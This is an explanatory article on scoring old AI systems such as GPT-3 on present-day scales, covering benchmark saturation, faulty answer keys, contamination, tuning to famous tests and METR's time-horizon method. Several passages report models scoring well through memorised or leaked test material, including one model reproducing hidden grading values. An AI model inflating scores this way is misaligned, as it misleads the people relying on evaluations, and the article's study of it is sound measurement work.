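# Scoring the past capability of a technology on a present-day scale

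## What does it mean to score a past technology on today's scale?

Scoring a past technology on a present-day scale means working out where the older technology stood on a recently written scale. Forecasters do this to learn how fast a technology has improved and to check old predictions against what happened. This is unusually difficult in artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers replace their tests every few years and companies withdraw their old systems, so records from different years are rarely comparable.

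Scoring a past technology on today's scale means asking, for example, how good GPT-3 was at mathematics in June 2020, on a scale from 2026. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text how to continue a passage. OpenAI, the American AI company, published a paper on it in May 2020 and began to offer outside developers access that June.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare systems. *MathNet* (2026) is a benchmark of 30,676 olympiad-level mathematics problems from 47 countries. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69.3% on it in April 2026. GPT-3, a much earlier OpenAI model, would almost certainly score close to zero. So would a pocket calculator, and a forecaster would learn nothing from those scores about how much the abilities of GPT-3 and the calculator differ.

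A rubric with lower levels does better. Suppose, for illustration, that a system reaches a level if it correctly answers more than half of a fair sample of that level's problems. Level 1 is addition and subtraction with numbers of up to three digits, Level 2 is grade-school word problems that take several steps, Level 3 is high-school competition problems, Level 4 is olympiad problems, and Level 5 is problems that mathematicians have not yet solved. The rubric's writers fix the criteria and thresholds before any scoring begins, and raters apply them unchanged to every date. Even with a fixed rubric, the question about GPT-3 has four answers.

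### GPT-3 in June 2020, four ways

The contemporaneous score is the one people gave at the time, on the scale then in use. OpenAI's 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* tested GPT-3 on ten arithmetic tasks, each with 2,000 random problems, and accepted only exact answers. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with about 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. It scored 29.2% on two-digit multiplication and 21.3% on expressions with three single digits, such as 9*(7+5). The paper described this as "reasonable proficiency at moderately complex arithmetic". That was fair in 2020, because the next smaller model in the series got two-digit sums right only half the time. On the 2026 scale, the same performance gets the lowest score.

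For the as-of score, a rater working today applies the 2026 rubric but admits only evidence that was public by the as-of date, here 30 June 2020. The arithmetic results put GPT-3 at Level 1 with little doubt. Level 2 is harder to judge because GSM8K, the usual benchmark of grade-school word problems, did not appear until 2021. The rater has to infer from GPT-3's 21.3% on single-digit problems with two operations that it would be unlikely to solve word problems with several steps. So the as-of score is Level 1, with a note that the ruling on Level 2 rests on inference. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) has a similar rule for scoring research proposals from 0 to 3 on the evidence available at the time of evaluation. If that evidence cannot separate two neighbouring levels, the assessor notes the gap and does not assume the stronger claim.

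A rater in 2026 knows what happened after the period being scored, and any of that knowledge that affects the score is look-ahead leakage. Citing a test from 2021 would be an obvious example. A subtler one would be treating the 21.3% generously because later researchers found better ways to prompt such models. *FinanceHarness* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents on financial research, gives each question a cutoff date and discards the whole run if it detects leakage. This is harsher than deducting points, but it is justified because nobody can tell how much of an answer depends on later information once it has been included. Psychologists call the human form of this problem hindsight bias.

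The hindsight score uses the same rubric and the same date, June 2020, but counts everything known today, including results published later. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave GPT-3 high-school competition problems, and it answered 5.2% correctly. A university student who disliked mathematics got 8 out of 20. These results rule out Level 3. For Level 2, the research group Epoch AI lists a score of 9% on GSM8K on its model database page *GPT-3 175B (davinci)*. A table in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) gives 33% after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Both GSM8K scores are below 50%, so the hindsight score is still Level 1, though it now rests on direct tests.

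Later evidence can also cast doubt on a score. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) found that GPT-3 added and subtracted correctly within 1,000 but broke down on larger numbers. It correctly answered 99999999 for 12345678 + 87654321, then gave the same answer for 12345678 + 8765432. The researchers guessed that GPT-3 was recalling sums from the internet and could not calculate at all. In 2020, OpenAI had searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. The search covered just two ways of writing a sum, so it may have missed some. It is still better evidence about three-digit arithmetic than a guess from a few eight-digit examples, so the Level 1 score stands.

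The re-measured score comes from running the old system today on a present-day test. The result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and procedures that testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Elicitation mattered for GPT-3 from the start. It scored about 80% on three-digit addition with worked examples in the prompt and 34.2% without them (*a survey on GPT-3*, 2022). The methods then improved. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples with written-out reasoning into the prompt, and the largest GPT model they tested more than doubled its score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* reports a similar effect from one sentence. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised accuracy on MultiArith, another set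 of word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%, while adding "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%.

Those two experiments took their main GPT results from text-davinci-002, a later relative of GPT-3 with extra tuning on data from as late as June 2021, so the numbers do not carry over to the model of June 2020. The second paper also found a large gain in the largest version of the original GPT-3. The closest existing result to a re-measured score for GPT-3 itself is probably from 2021, when researchers fine-tuned the model and added a verifier, a second model that picks the most promising solution from many attempts. Together, the two models reached 55% on GSM8K, just enough for Level 2. GPT-3 therefore scores one level higher when testers may use a method that nobody had published in June 2020.

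It seems better not to count that method towards a score dated June 2020. A technology includes what people know how to do with a machine as well as the machine itself, and in June 2020 nobody knew how to do this with GPT-3. Excluding the method also limits the hindsight score to methods that people had at the time and leaves later ones to the re-measured score. The argument for counting it is that the model already had the ability, and a better prompt, at least, needs no new machinery. The rubric has to state which rule applies, or two honest raters will disagree by a level.

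Most people can no longer test GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set 4 January 2024 as the date the original model would leave its public service and be replaced by a newer model, davinci-002. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, therefore tested davinci-002 and plotted the result at GPT-3's release date, relying on OpenAI's assurance that the two perform similarly. Davinci-002 is no longer available either; endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists its last day as 28 September 2026.

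### A notation

The score at date t under rubric R on evidence E is S(t; R, E). E(t) is all the evidence that was public by date t, R(t) is the scale in use at that date, and R alone is today's fixed rubric. The re-measured score for model m on benchmark B with elicitation h is M(m; B, h). It has a separate symbol because it comes from running the model, not from reading documents.

| Score | Notation | Question it answers |
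|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneous | S(t; R(t), E(t)) | How did people rate the technology at the time? |
| As-of | S(t; R, E(t)) | What could an informed outsider have concluded then, on today's scale? |
| Hindsight | S(t; R, E(today)) | As far as anyone now knows, what was true then? |
| Re-measured | M(m; B, h) | What can the old system do under today's methods? |

The as-of and hindsight scores differ only in E, so the gap between them reflects what the world has since learned about date t. The gap closes as t approaches today. Leakage also shrinks it by pulling the as-of score towards the hindsight score, so a suspiciously small gap for an old date is a warning sign. The contemporaneous and as-of scores differ in R, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense, like subtracting a school grade from a percentage. A hindsight score is also provisional because E(today) grows, so a hindsight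 score given to GPT-3 in 2021 may differ from one given in 2026. Each hindsight score should be labelled with both the date it describes and the date of the evidence.

The notation doesn't specify what is being scored. It may be one system, as with GPT-3, or the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given date. The public frontier includes only systems that outsiders knew about, so GPT-3 was not part of it on 1 May 2020, although OpenAI must already have had the model. Even once GPT-3 was public, it was not clearly the frontier in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a specialised model from the same period that solved more than 95% of a set of symbolic integration problems, while GPT-3 was failing at two-digit multiplication. Anyone who scores "AI at mathematics" for June 2020 has to decide whether to count a program that only solves integrals.

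Which of the four scores to use depends on the purpose. Judging whether a school board in 2020 should have foreseen automated homework requires the as-of score, since the board could not have read papers from 2022. Somebody deciding whether to release an old model to the public today needs the re-measured score, because its users will use today's prompts.

### Why forecasters want a series

Forecasters usually want scores for many dates, and what they most often want from them is a growth rate. Kwa and colleagues, for example, estimate that the length of software task that frontier models can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the early part of that trend rests on models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The kind of score affects the answer. Epoch AI gives 95% as the best result on GSM8K. Counted from GPT-3's plain 9%, the frontier has risen 86 points. Counted from the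 55% that GPT-3 reached with fine-tuning and a verifier, it has risen 40. The larger figure mixes better models with better ways of using them, and the smaller one comes closer to the improvement in the models alone. (It comes only closer, since a test on which the best score is 95% has little room left to show a difference.)

Economists have the same need. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) models employment with a term for how much frontier capability rose over a period. The regressions don't require a figure for that rise because they compare occupations within a period, and the rise is the same for all of them. A researcher would need the figure to test whether a given rise in capability eliminated more jobs in one period than in another.

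A series of scores also lets forecasters grade old predictions. In March 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues projected that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 40% on their competition problems. GPT-3 has 175 billion, so the projection called for a model more than 10^23 times as large. No such model exists or could exist, yet by April 2026 Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro was scoring 78.4% on the olympiad-level problems of *MathNet*. The projection failed completely as a guide to what was coming, but that doesn't settle whether it was a bad forecast when it was made. Hendrycks and colleagues offered it as a reason to expect that progress would take new algorithms, and they had tried having models write out their solutions before answering, which lowered accuracy. Wei and colleagues reported the opposite ten months later, on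 larger models and easier problems. Judging whether a forecaster could have done better therefore takes as-of scores, because hindsight scores show only how far the forecast missed.

Scoring the past also helps forecasters estimate base rates, or how often something has happened before. A forecaster estimating the chance that AI will rise a level within the next year will want to know how often it has done so and how long it stayed at each level. Forecasters can count these rises as long as every date is scored on the same scale, but they can't calculate a doubling time from the levels, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4.

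Scores published at the time seldom meet that condition. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition in 2020 and GPT-5 scored 69.3% on *MathNet* in 2026, so a chart that plotted both numbers on one scale would show AI getting worse at mathematics. This is partly because benchmark makers often choose tasks that current models fail, as Kwa and colleagues point out, so the scale gets harder as the technology improves. Systems of the same generation can be just as hard to compare. When researchers at Stanford set out to test 30 language models from 12 providers on a common set of tests, they found that the original papers for Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic had no datasets in common. For several other models, they could find essentially no public results.

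## Why not run today's models on old benchmarks?

When an old model and a new one have no test in common, researchers can run the new model on a test that the old one took. Most old benchmarks are free to download, and a run may take no more than an afternoon. The result is a score for the new model, written M(new model; old benchmark, today's elicitation) in the notation above. It provides no direct information about the old model unless the old model answered the same questions under the same conditions.

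Benchmark scores depend heavily on the test conditions. GPT-3 scored 9% on GSM8K with a plain prompt and 55% with extra help, so a researcher who runs a 2026 model with a plain prompt should compare its score with the 9%. Even that comparison is loose, because the newer model will usually write out its reasoning unasked and GPT-3 did not. The new model's own score can also be misleading.

### The ceiling

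Epoch AI points out that a test can separate two models only while both score in the middle of its range. On an easy test, good and very good models all score close to 100%. On olympiad problems, GPT-3 and a pocket calculator would both score close to zero. Scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability grows. If the curve is logistic, as is usually assumed, a gain in capability that takes one model from 50% to 63% takes another only from 95% to 97%. A forecaster who plots yearly scores on an old test will therefore see progress slow near the top even if capability is rising steadily.

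Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the best result the test allows. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, s1 − s5, divide it by the standard error of that gap, SE, and compute an index:

exp(−((s1 − s5) / SE)²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks into the noise. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 came out at 0.7 or higher.

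The finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues handle noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. Suppose the top five models on such a test score from 95% to 97%. The index is then 0.85, which they class as high saturation. If the formula uses all 1,000 questions instead, the index is 0.005, which they class as very low. When they checked the effect of this change, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The order from most to least saturated changed little, so it is more dependable than that finding.

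Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, since private and public tests had similar scores on the index. But only four of the 60 tests were private, which is too few to be sure.

### Wrong answer keys

Part of the gap between a top score and 100% comes from errors in the test itself. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 30 of them. A model that answered every question correctly would score 97%. If Model A scores 95% and Model B scores 97%, B may be perfect, and A may have made only 20 real mistakes. Or B may have given the key's wrong answer on all 30, perhaps because the key was in its training data, in which case it answered only 940 questions correctly.

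A's true accuracy could be anywhere from 92% to 98%, and B's anywhere from 94% to 100%, so A could be as much as four points better than B or eight points worse. Chance adds to the uncertainty. If the questions are a random sample of those the test could have included, the 95% interval for the two-point gap runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, without accounting for errors in the answer key.

Real tests can be worse than this. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. From 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise broken, and corrected the answer to one more. About 48% of models' errors on the original sample came from faults in the test. On SVAMP,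 another set of word problems, the figure was 77%. One SVAMP question states that you had 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags you have, and the answer key gives 2. The method misses bad questions where every model agrees with the key, so the benchmarks may contain more errors than the study found.

The cleaning also uncovered real model failures. Several leading models of early 2025 were told that someone had stirred coffee with a pen and that "it got full of ink", and they took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee. A forecaster who attributes every remaining error to the answer key would miss these failures.

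Errors can be far more common in hard tests, because few people can check the answers. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems. Tiers 1-3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem, and after second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 had errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1-3 and removed 5. It corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7.

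Epoch AI gives the first version's error rates as 43% for Tiers 1-3 and 40% for Tier 4. The Tier 4 figure probably leaves out the two public problems, since 19 of 50 would be 38%. For models tested only on the first version, Epoch AI divides the raw score by one minus the error rate, so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. A raw score of 40% on Tiers 1-3 becomes 0.40 / 0.57, or about 70%. Under the earlier estimate of a 1 in 20 error rate, it would have become 42%.

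The formula assumes that a model gets no credit on a flawed problem, so it overstates the score of any model that happened to match a wrong answer in the key. When a model has taken both versions, Epoch AI uses only its score on the second, which is clearly better than rescaling.

In programming benchmarks the answer key is a set of automatic checks, and these can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, which a model must fix without seeing the checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the checks import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that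 name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

Of the 500 tasks, 82 are flawed, so a model that worked only from the descriptions would struggle to get past about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a forecaster could easily have mistaken that for a slowdown in AI progress.

### Contamination

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a parameter that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. The test questions or their answers had been in the training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce some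 of the original fixes or task descriptions, and Gemini needed only a task's identification number to do so.

Contamination is a particular problem for comparisons across time because it favours the newer model. A test published in 2021 has been online for five years, so it may be in the training data of any model trained since then, but it cannot be in the training data of a model from 2020.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of models' GSM8K scores came from memory by giving them GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems written by people. The new problems matched the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved slightly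 more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was probably no harder. Some models still had accuracy up to 8% lower on the new set, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size. The leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, and found little difference between the two sets. This is weak evidence that the sets are equally difficult. Both models are smaller than GPT-3, which scored 9% on GSM8K, so they probably scored too low on both sets for a difference in difficulty to show much. The comparisons with people are more convincing.

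The leading models may have held up because their makers cleaned the training data or because the models could really do the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for just one model.

Later researchers deliberately trained models on test questions, and they disagree on whether rewording a test removes the advantage this gives. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, the competition problems on which GPT-3 had scored 5.2%. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, and about 100 raised them to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores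 fell to almost zero.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) found that training a model on the facts behind a test's answers helped even when the questions were reworded. The test had 2,048 artificial programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and the right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could learn only in training. Singh trained pairs of copies of two models. In each pair, one copy was trained on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the other half. Training on a task's fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded.

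The findings probably disagree because the small models had memorised text, which a new wording disrupts, while Singh's models had learned facts that hold in any wording. Rewording an old test should therefore expose a model that has memorised the questions, but it may miss one that has learned the answers as facts.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has the most direct evidence. The researchers tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same tests, with answers. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and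 it dropped from first to last among the four models.

The lower figure understates the model's ability. On GSM8K the same rule cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, although ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. It seems best to treat the two figures as upper and lower estimates.

### Tuning to a famous test

A developer can also raise a score without using the test questions, by training a model on similar ones or adapting it to the expected answer format. Zhang and colleagues found that many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. A famous old test is especially vulnerable to this, since developers have had years to train models for it.

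*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a newer case. MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, makes small changes to 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a 2026 programming benchmark. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a Chinese model, solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Tuning may not explain all of these drops. If the changes made the tasks harder, every model would do worse, and these two fell by similar amounts.

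Researchers cannot always separate tuning from contamination. One task in another benchmark is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, without being given vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden checks use.

Such findings apply only to the models tested. In October 2024, a team at Apple reported that models did worse on GSM8K problems with altered numbers. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* revisits the question with 2026 models because its author was frustrated that people still cited the old result as if it applied to those models.

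### Changes in prompts, tools and graders

A score depends on how the testers run the test, even when the questions are the same and the model is honest. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software that models use to work on SWE-bench Verified, the computing environment, and the limit on how much text a model may process. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved "significantly". Epoch AI re-ran key models and left results from the old set-up out of its default chart. Anyone who compared an old model's result from 2025 with a new model's result from March 2026 would have counted the gain from the upgrade as progress in AI.

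Graders change as well. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used free testing program was marking MATH answers incorrectly, accepting only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions. The program's developers fixed this in August 2025, so an unchanged model could have gained many points on MATH that month.

Other differences are harmless. AI companies have often left out SWE-bench tasks that would not run on their computers. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI leaves out 16 and calculates that this would move GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Finding out which differences matter usually requires running at least one model both ways.

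### The retirement of benchmarks

Most benchmarks eventually drop out of use. Vendrow and colleagues describe the typical pattern, in which researchers publish a test on which current models score below 50%, scores climb until they level off at around 90% to 95%, and the field moves on to something harder. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it made the same switch on its public dashboard. But *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* already counts Pro among the tests that newer ones are replacing. One of the newer tests is DeepSWE, the source of the tasks on which Kimi-K3.1-Pro lost almost 16 points after small changes.

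The companies that compile rankings do the same. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the company's methods, lists MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025 among its "legacy" tests. All three were standard measures not long ago.

Retiring a benchmark hurts forecasters mainly because new models stop getting scores on the tests that old models took. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MATH-500 or MMLU (a large set of exam questions), the tests on which the Indian models had their best results. A missing score doesn't prove that a model has reached the ceiling, since a company may skip a test to save money or to avoid publishing an unflattering score. A forecaster who needs the score has to run the test, and any re-run of the old model has to happen before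 its maker withdraws it.

### When an old test can connect two eras

A shared old test is still the most direct way to compare two models if both score in the middle of its range. Suppose an old model gets 30% and a new one 70% on the same 1,000 questions, again with 3% of the answers in the key wrong. In the worst case, those errors could shrink the 40-point gap to 34 points or stretch it to 46, and chance could shift it by about four more points either way. These faults hardly matter here, although they made it impossible to tell which model was better when the scores were 95% and 97%.

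No source sets exact limits for the middle of the range, but 20% to 80% is a reasonable rule of thumb. The lower limit is higher for multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone may give a score of 25%.

Both models also have to answer the same version of the questions, with the same prompt, tools, number of attempts and grader. Any correction to the answer key has to apply to both. If the old model's individual answers survive, the forecaster can regrade them without running the model again. If only the total score survives, the forecaster can rescale it, as Epoch AI does, but has to guess how the old model did on the flawed questions.

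Contamination or tuning may have inflated the new model's score on the old test. The best available check is a fresh set of equally difficult questions, such as GSM1k in 2024. If the new model does about as well on the fresh set, its old-test score is probably sound. If it does clearly worse, the forecaster should test both models on the fresh set, which is possible only while the old model can still be run.

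None of the tests described so far can compare GPT-3 with the models of 2026, because their abilities are too far apart. GPT-3 was already at the ceiling on two-digit addition and close to the floor on GSM8K and MATH. To compare them, a forecaster needs models from the years between, with each model and the one before it scoring in the middle range on a shared test. The forecaster also needs a statistical method to combine these comparisons.

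## What happens when old models take today's tests?

A forecaster can also give an old model a present-day test, which produces a re-measured score, M(old model; new test, today's elicitation). This usually fails, either because the modern test is so hard that the old model scores zero or because the old model is no longer available. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran into both problems and recorded in detail how it handled them. Kwa and colleagues at METR found the seven-month doubling in the length of software tasks that frontier models can complete.

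### The 50% time horizon

METR scores a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has an even chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

To calculate horizons, Kwa and colleagues had people with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks they had no such times and made estimates. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

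p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h is the model's horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose that a model completes 80% of the tasks that take a person 8 minutes and 20% of those that take 200 minutes. Undoing σ turns 80% into ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 and 20% into −1.39, which gives two equations:

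1.39 = β × (ln h − ln 8)

−1.39 = β × (ln h − ln 200)

Adding the two equations gives 2 ln h = ln 8 + ln 200, so h is the square root of 8 × 200, or 40 minutes. Putting this value into either equation gives β = 0.86. The formula predicts that the model will complete about 18% of four-hour tasks.

A real fit uses every task and gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. OpenAI's o1 had a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes, close to this invented model's. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 minutes is reliable only on much shorter tasks.

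### Tasks short enough for GPT-2

The 2025 study used 170 tasks. HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, supplied 97 of them. A typical one requires the model to write a script that converts data from one format to another, which took people 56 minutes. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

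At first the researchers had only these two collections, and only models from 2023 onwards could do any of the tasks. The trend was shaky. Horizons seemed to double about every six months overall, but about every three months among the 2024 models alone. Adding GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have extended the record back to 2019, but both would have failed nearly every task.

Kwa and colleagues therefore wrote 66 very short tasks, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, where one of the files is called credentials.txt. Others are to fill in a missing word of code or do a simple sum. METR's usual way of timing people adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which is longer than a two-second task itself, so its staff built a separate web page to time the short tasks.

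The researchers wrote 71 tasks before running any model on them, then dropped only those that more than one person had failed. They also developed the prompt on a different set of tasks. This matters because a task writer who can see GPT-2's answers may, without meaning to, keep the tasks that put GPT-2 on the trend line. The blinding could not be complete, since anyone in the field in 2025 knew roughly what GPT-2 could do, and the researchers aimed for tasks of 2 to 15 seconds so that they could measure the old models. Still, choosing a range of difficulty in advance does much less harm than choosing tasks by their results.

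The average success rates show why the short tasks were necessary:

| Model | 66 short tasks | HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run |
| davinci-002 (in place of GPT-3) | 65% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (in place of GPT-3.5) | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 98% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% |

One weakness is that no model here scores between 20% and 80% on both sets, so none connects them the way a shared test can connect two eras. Only the human times put a two-second task and a two-hour task on one scale. As a check, the researchers fitted a trend to the longer tasks and the models from 2023 onwards. The doubling time was 172 days, compared with 207 days for the full record, a difference within the margin of error. This somewhat supports putting the short tasks on the same scale, although the trend before 2023 is still based on three models.

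The human times for the short tasks and for HCAST are not quite comparable. The clock for the short tasks started after people had read the general instructions, while HCAST times include that reading. When METR staff watched 50 recordings, they found that people often spent between 25% and 75% of a 5-to-15-minute task reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If instructions take up half of a six-minute task, the work itself takes three minutes, and a model with a six-minute horizon would be one doubling closer to GPT-2 than the chart suggests.

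Guessing also inflates the scores of the weakest models. If a model can answer 20% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest, it will score about 40%, which is what GPT-2 scored. GPT-2 could probably answer more than 20%, because some of the short tasks had no options to choose from. But the formula doesn't correct for guessing, so GPT-2's horizon of two seconds is still likely to be somewhat too long. Kwa and colleagues note that this affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3, but it matters to anyone who wants a score for 2019.

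### Assigned zeros and substitute models

GPT-2 can't take in enough text at once to work with METR's test software, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it a score of zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. They chose zero because davinci-002, a far more capable model, had scored zero when they ran it. Leaving out GPT-2's assigned scores barely changed the results. Assigning a score without a test is about as safe here as it can be, because GPT-2 was far below the level required, but a model close to that level would need to be tested.

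The zero for davinci-002 is harder to interpret, because some of its failures reflect unfamiliarity with the test software as well as lack of ability. The software requires commands in a particular format, with the name of a tool in angle brackets. Davinci-002 got the format wrong even after a reminder, so its commands never ran. The researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks getting good performance out of o1, and the same amount of time on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They made at most minor changes for the other models. With the same attention, davinci-002 might have completed a few of the one-minute tasks, but probably not the hour-long ones, given that GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

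Like GPT-3, the models that OpenAI had called GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so the researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct instead. They plotted its result at GPT-3.5's release date, again relying on OpenAI's description of the newer model as equivalent.

Testers could have checked OpenAI's description of davinci-002 by giving it the same arithmetic problems and prompts that GPT-3 was given in 2020, since GPT-3's results are public. A score of around 80% on three-digit addition would have been decent evidence that the two models were alike, and a score of 95% would have been a sign that they differed. Outsiders can no longer do this now that davinci-002 is gone too. A substitute may also have learned from text written after the original's release, and no prompt can remove the resulting look-ahead leakage from its score.

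### The January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 revision of the test that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, leaving 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. METR also replaced its own test software with Inspect, a free program from the UK AI Security Institute.

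METR had published horizons for 33 models and re-estimated 14 of them. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. These are some of the new estimates, in minutes:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
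| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Although none of these models had changed, the new estimates raised the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of the November 2023 GPT-4 from 16 to 59, or from four doublings to nearly six. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

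The new software explains little of this. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. With the switch to Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, three models scored almost the same with either program. METR ran the March 2023 GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, shortly before OpenAI withdrew the model, so its 35% drop must come from the tasks and from chance.

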